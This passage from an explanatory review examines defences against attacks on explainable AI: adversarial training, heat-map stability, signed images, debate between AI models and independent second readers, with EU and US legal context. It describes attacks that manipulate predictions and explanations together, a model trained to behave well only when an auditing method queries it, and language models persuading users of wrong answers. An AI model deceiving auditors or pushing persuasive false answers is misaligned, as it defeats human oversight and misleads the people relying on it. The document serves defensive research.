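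$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\epsilon$ limits its size, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ with correct labels $y$.

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this method with training on explanations. They trained networks to recognise animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 2% of its range. At one camera location, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 3.6%. The accuracy of the network trained with the combined method fell from 78.7% to 42.4%, so it still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures. When the researchers allowed larger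 changes, its accuracy on the wildlife photographs dropped to between 10% and 20%.

All the attacks in these tests targeted only the label. A joint attack must also control the heat map, which could make it harder to carry out against a robust network, but targeting both made ADV² only slightly less effective against ordinary networks.

Adversarial training requires nothing from the user, but the errors that remain may be the hardest for a non-expert to notice. A robust network presumably fails first on pictures that already resemble another class, such as a Great Pyrenees that could pass for a Kuvasz. Adversarial training also doesn't protect against content tampering.

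Adversarial training can improve explanations as a side effect. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that it often leads image models to learn features that people find easier to interpret, but that it can make explanations less faithful in models for other kinds of data. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) tries the reverse. It uses LIME's explanations as a training signal, on the theory that a model is harder to attack if it relies on stable, sensible features.

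### A stable heat map or a sensitive one?

Chen and colleagues also trained their network to keep its heat map steady under attack. They added a penalty to the loss,

$$+\,\lambda\,\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{\text{adv}})\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map, $x$ is the original image and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked one. In the ADV² paper, Zhang and colleagues did the opposite. Their method, adversarial interpretation distillation, applies to RTS, the explanation method that uses a separate network to draw the map. While training that network, they added

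$$-\,\lVert g(x)-g(\mathcal{A}(x))\rVert_1 ,$$

where $g$ is the map and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the image after an ADV² attack. The minus sign rewards a map that changes when someone attacks the image.

The two methods defend against different attacks. A steady map protects a radiologist who has the right diagnosis but relies on the map to decide where to take a biopsy. A sensitive map helps when the attacker has changed the diagnosis and is trying to keep the map the same.

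*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 review of explainable machine learning under attack, describes a dilemma in which defending against one attacker can help another. If the developer makes explanations stable, an attacker who changes only the prediction keeps the original explanation without extra effort. If the developer instead requires the explanation to change whenever the prediction does, that helps an attacker who wants to change both. The developer therefore has to decide which attack is more likely, and a user who doesn't know which choice the developer made cannot tell whether an unchanged explanation is reassuring.

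Adversarial interpretation distillation worked in Zhang and colleagues' tests. ADV² could no longer keep the heat maps close to the originals, while the maps for unaltered pictures stayed almost the same. The retrained network also responded more clearly when random noise caused a misclassification. But the researchers tested the method on only one type of explanation and detected the change by comparing each attacked map with the map of the original picture. A user sees only the attacked map, so they need to know roughly what a proper one looks like. Finding the dark spot may be enough for a photograph of a mole, but for an X-ray the user needs to know where the disease would appear.

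An attacker could also choose a map that suits the false label instead of preserving the original one. In the Covid-19 example, marking both lungs evenly made the label "normal" more believable. A defence that rewards any change from the original map does not rule this out.

Another way to improve explanations, also used by Chen and colleagues, is to train the model's heat map to match a reference that marks the relevant object. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that such training resembles an attack on the model's explanations, because the model might learn merely to produce the right map without using the right evidence. Chen and colleagues partly checked for this by removing the highlighted region from each picture and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. At the same camera location, it fell by 58 points with this guidance and by 38 without it, so the guided maps did seem to show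 evidence that the model used. However, guidance did not make the model more robust at that location, where accuracy under attack was 42.4% with guidance and 42.8% without it.

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. For a network that uses ReLU, the developer can calculate a region around an image in which the gradient stays constant. Attacks within that region cannot alter a simple gradient map, but they may still change the prediction. In the earlier example of a model with one lesion pixel and 100 background pixels, the gradient is the same for every image, so the guarantee always holds, yet an attacker could change "disease" to "healthy" by shifting each background pixel by 0.06.

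### Comparing explanations and detecting attacks

Zhang and colleagues suggest running several explanation methods at once, because an image that controls one type of explanation rarely controls another. In their tests, images built against RTS changed the RTS map by an average of only 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the mask explanation by 0.20.

These methods can disagree even when nobody has interfered, and an attacker can target all of them. Zhang and colleagues left both problems to future work. Noppel and Wressnegger note that attacks sometimes carry over between similar methods, and that an attacker can deliberately aim for this.

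Baniecki and Biecek describe a related defence by Rieger and Hansen, who average the maps from several explanation methods. When an attacker manipulated one map, the average of the others stayed close to the original. This is useful if the prediction is right and the attacker has changed only the explanation. In a joint attack on the prediction and the explanation, averaging hides the disagreement between maps that would warn the user.

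A user who compares several maps has to know what each method measures, and few doctors do. In the ImageNet test by Nguyen and colleagues, even machine-learning researchers did no better than the public when both used heat maps. It makes more sense for software to compare the maps and raise an alarm. But because attacks are rare, most alarms would probably be false, as would most of those raised by radiologists looking for altered mammograms. A radiologist could respond to each alarm by reading the image again without the model, but a patient or a claims clerk would have to find someone who can read it.

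Detectors that rely on explanations have a more basic weakness, because an attacker who can control the explanation can make it look normal to the detector too, as the "full disguise" backdoor did to Februus. Noppel and Wressnegger expect detectors that look for other signs, such as unusual activity inside the network, to keep working against attacks on explanations. In 2024, however, they knew of no study that had tested such defences, either for cleaning suspicious inputs or for removing an explanation-changing backdoor from a model.

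*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents XSEC, a model that produces an explanation as part of its prediction. In two examples of network traffic that XSEC had misclassified, the explanation showed that the prediction relied on features whose values were unusual for the predicted class. A security analyst who knows the typical values could catch the mistake. But these errors were not caused by an attack, and the paper leaves to future work whether XSEC is robust to attackers who adapt to the explanation.

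A dishonest developer can deceive auditors by training a model to behave well whenever LIME or a similar method queries it. Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence by Carmichael and Scheirer that compares the method's altered copies of an input with real data and discards the abnormal ones. This leaves fewer queries that the model can recognise and treat differently. In one example, the defence partly restored an explanation showing that race was the main influence on a model's predictions. The auditor needs representative data and some statistical knowledge, but does not need to judge individual cases.

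Few of these defences have been tested with users. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek single out one exception, a study in which Schneider and colleagues asked 140 crowd workers whether a model had correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative. Manipulated explanations deceived many of the workers, even though the task required only an understanding of the language.

### Signed images and provenance records

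A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed an image since the scanner or camera produced it. The device computes a short code from the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The viewing software computes the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key. If a single pixel has changed, the hashes differ and the check fails. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, allows such signatures. C2PA, an industry standard for recording the provenance, or history, of photographs and other media, also lets each program that edits a file add a signed entry describing the edit.

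Signatures work equally well against adversarial noise and forged tumours if the attacker alters the image after the device has signed it. They would have exposed the attack by Mirsky and colleagues, who intercepted a scan between the scanner and the hospital archive. Software checks the signature, so the user does not need medical knowledge. This is a major advantage when even experienced radiologists fail to recognise an altered image.

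An attacker could act before the image is signed. A dermatologist could photograph a mole from several angles and submit the most alarming picture, an eye doctor could stick an adversarial patch on the lens, or someone could photograph a forged picture on a screen. All of these images would have valid signatures. An attacker could also steal a signing key, or alter the image after its signature is checked but before it reaches the model. Many programs resize or compress images, which invalidates the original signature, so each program has to sign the new version and becomes another possible target.

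The user still has to decide what to do when a signature is missing. If many clinics use older equipment that cannot sign images, a missing signature is only weak evidence of tampering. An insurer could refuse unsigned images, but a doctor treating a patient urgently might have to accept one. Signatures on images also do not protect against a backdoor in the model or tampering with the software that displays the explanation.

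### Judging before seeing the answer

Seeing a system's answer first can influence how the user looks at the case. One remedy is to make users record their own judgement beforehand. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this with two other ways of making people reflect, which were delaying the AI's advice and showing it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, participants overrelied on the AI less with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

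Later experiments with language models show that committing to an answer is often not enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded a best guess, then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when the model was wrong, but their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% the model achieved alone.

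In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model. For some participants, the model argued for the wrong answer in every conversation that established its track record. When participants received no feedback, this model still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that had always been right.

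Feedback made a large difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the unhelpful model persuaded them only 21% of the time and the helpful one 67%. A hospital could give doctors similar feedback by telling them what later tests found. But an attacker who interferes only occasionally would leave the system with a good record, and a good record made the model in this study more persuasive even when it then argued for something false. In the first experiment, the researchers tested this on the question each participant had been least sure about. People in a preliminary test answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so these results are weak evidence about experts who have good reasons for their answer.

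Having users record a judgement before they see the model's answer does not stop human error confirmation. The user rechecks a case only if the model disagrees with the recorded judgement, and this attack makes the model agree. An attacker who can read the recorded judgement can also use it to choose which cases to target. A hospital can reduce that risk by securing the judgement separately from the model and its inputs until the model has answered.

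Agreement may also make the user more confident in a mistake. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) examined how people judged claims about Covid-19 with help from an AI. When a single AI adviser agreed with someone's initial belief, it often reinforced that belief whether or not it was true. Any confirmation of errors was unintentional, but the effect on the user would be the same if an attacker had arranged the agreement.

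### Making the answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe what influenced the model. A heat map on a lung image shows where the model found its evidence, but the viewer still has to diagnose the disease. By contrast, a route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, even if they could not have found the route themselves.

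A coherent explanation can mislead a user who can check only part of it. Suppose a bank's system rejects an applicant and gives the reason "income is below 20,000". The applicant can check their own income but not whether the bank applies that rule. If their income is below 20,000, the explanation looks sound, but an attacker could have used that true fact and falsified only the rule.

In medicine, a system could show a measurement on the scan or place the patient's earlier scan beside the new one, much as a real X-ray helped radiologists spot forgeries in the test by Wang and colleagues. The comparison works only if the earlier scan comes from a source the attacker cannot control. The user also needs domain expertise to decide which differences matter.

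For written answers, software can check that a quotation appears in the cited source. This catches invented quotations, but the user still has to decide whether the passage supports the answer. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers did so because they misjudged whether a source supported the AI, not because they couldn't find the source.

More time to check does not always help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants saw long answers written by GPT-4 and could research the questions online. Some also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. One possible reason is that a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. A person who confirms several of them may feel reassured without checking the statement the answer depends on.

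Asking the model difficult questions can be more productive. In the first study, Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the model's initial guess was wrong but the participant ended up giving the right answer. In 40 of them, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model simply switched to supporting the correct answer. Questioning therefore requires persistence more than expert knowledge, but it depends on the model being inconsistent. An attacker who has changed the model's instructions can prepare it for obvious questions.

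### Debate before a non-expert judge

A user who cannot find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone else points it out. In a debate, two AI models defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a human or another model then chooses between the answers. Debate mainly addresses persuasive explanations for wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The judges were deliberately made non-experts by letting only the debaters read the story. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one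 otherwise.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debater and adviser. They asked people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters had no hidden text or verified quotations.

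| Judges | Without help | After one AI adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues: people with an adviser | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro and colleagues: people with a debate | 41% | – | 58% |

The newer study supports the earlier one, but the benefit was smaller. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, which left it more room to improve, so the final difference of about nine points is a better measure of the benefit than the change within each group. An accuracy of 58% is still only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

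Evidence probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent an alternative story and the judge could not find out. Carro and colleagues review other replication attempts, which have had mixed results. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it did not help in an early experiment with short debates. When everyone had the same information, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

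A simpler version is to show the user both sides at once. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before questioning the model. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. Showing both sides is therefore more useful when an attack is likely than when the model is nearly always right.

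Debate can be particularly valuable against an attacker who writes persuasive text. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was, because the adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. The judges' confidence was also informative. Human judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 94% of the time, although this covered only 65% of the questions. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who met the same threshold were right 74% of the time.

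An attacker would need to break one of the conditions that make debate work. In all of these experiments, one of the two answers was correct and a debater defended it. If the attacker can influence which answers the system puts forward, both answers may be wrong. If both debaters look at the same tampered scan, neither can point to a tumour that the attacker has erased. Adversarial noise could have a similar effect if both debaters use the same vision model. The attacker could also weaken the honest debater's arguments. Weak arguments for the right answer were already the most common reason that human judges made mistakes in the 2024 study.

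Software may not be able to replace the human judge. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges were older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, which might do better. However, an attacker could target the judging model as well as the debaters.

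### Independent second readers

A second reader addresses human error confirmation more directly than any change to the interface. If the first doctor misses a disease and the model agrees, a colleague who has seen neither answer may still find it. Suppose each doctor misses 10 of 100 cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one case on average. In practice, doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases. If the second doctor misses half of the cases the first missed, both miss five.

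An attacker can mislead a second reader by choosing cases that most specialists misread, such as disease hidden behind the heart. Tampering with the scan's content misleads the second reader too, because both readers look at the altered scan. To detect the tampering, the second reader would need different evidence, such as a new scan or a blood test.

Combining people's independent answers improves accuracy more than having them discuss the question. Carro and colleagues regrouped the answers people gave after reading a debate and counted them as votes. Majority voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident votes raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. When other participants discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). The participants were non-experts judging written arguments, so the figures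 do not apply directly to radiologists.

The results from the model judges show why discussion can fail. In groups of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Outnumbered judges abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the reverse was true in groups of different models. For an explainable system, a second opinion from another copy of the same model would add little, because the copy would be vulnerable to the same attack.

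### What the law assumes about the reviewer

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their outputs, including adversarial examples and data poisoning. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

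These duties are not yet in force. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The AI Act requires the most human checking for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes an independent second reader a legal requirement for a task that most people have some ability to do, comparing two faces. The Act has no such general rule for medical images, where a second reader would need much rarer skills.

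American law has a narrower rule, which exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA asks developers to describe, in plain language, the software's inputs, its logic and the data behind it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray and skin-lesion classifiers discussed here would still count as devices. It is more relevant to systems that give written advice based on a patient's records and published guidelines.

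The AI Act therefore depends on a trained person being able to resist automation bias, and the American exemption on a professional being able to judge the reasons on their merits. A joint attack undermines the American assumption more directly, because the reasons it supplies look reviewable. A physician could read a recommendation, find the quoted passage in the cited guideline and still accept the wrong treatment. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since radiologists' stated distrust of AI did little to protect them in the chest X-ray study. Neither the EU's oversight article nor the American exemption requires a developer to measure how often qualified reviewers reject a wrong answer that comes with a convincing explanation.
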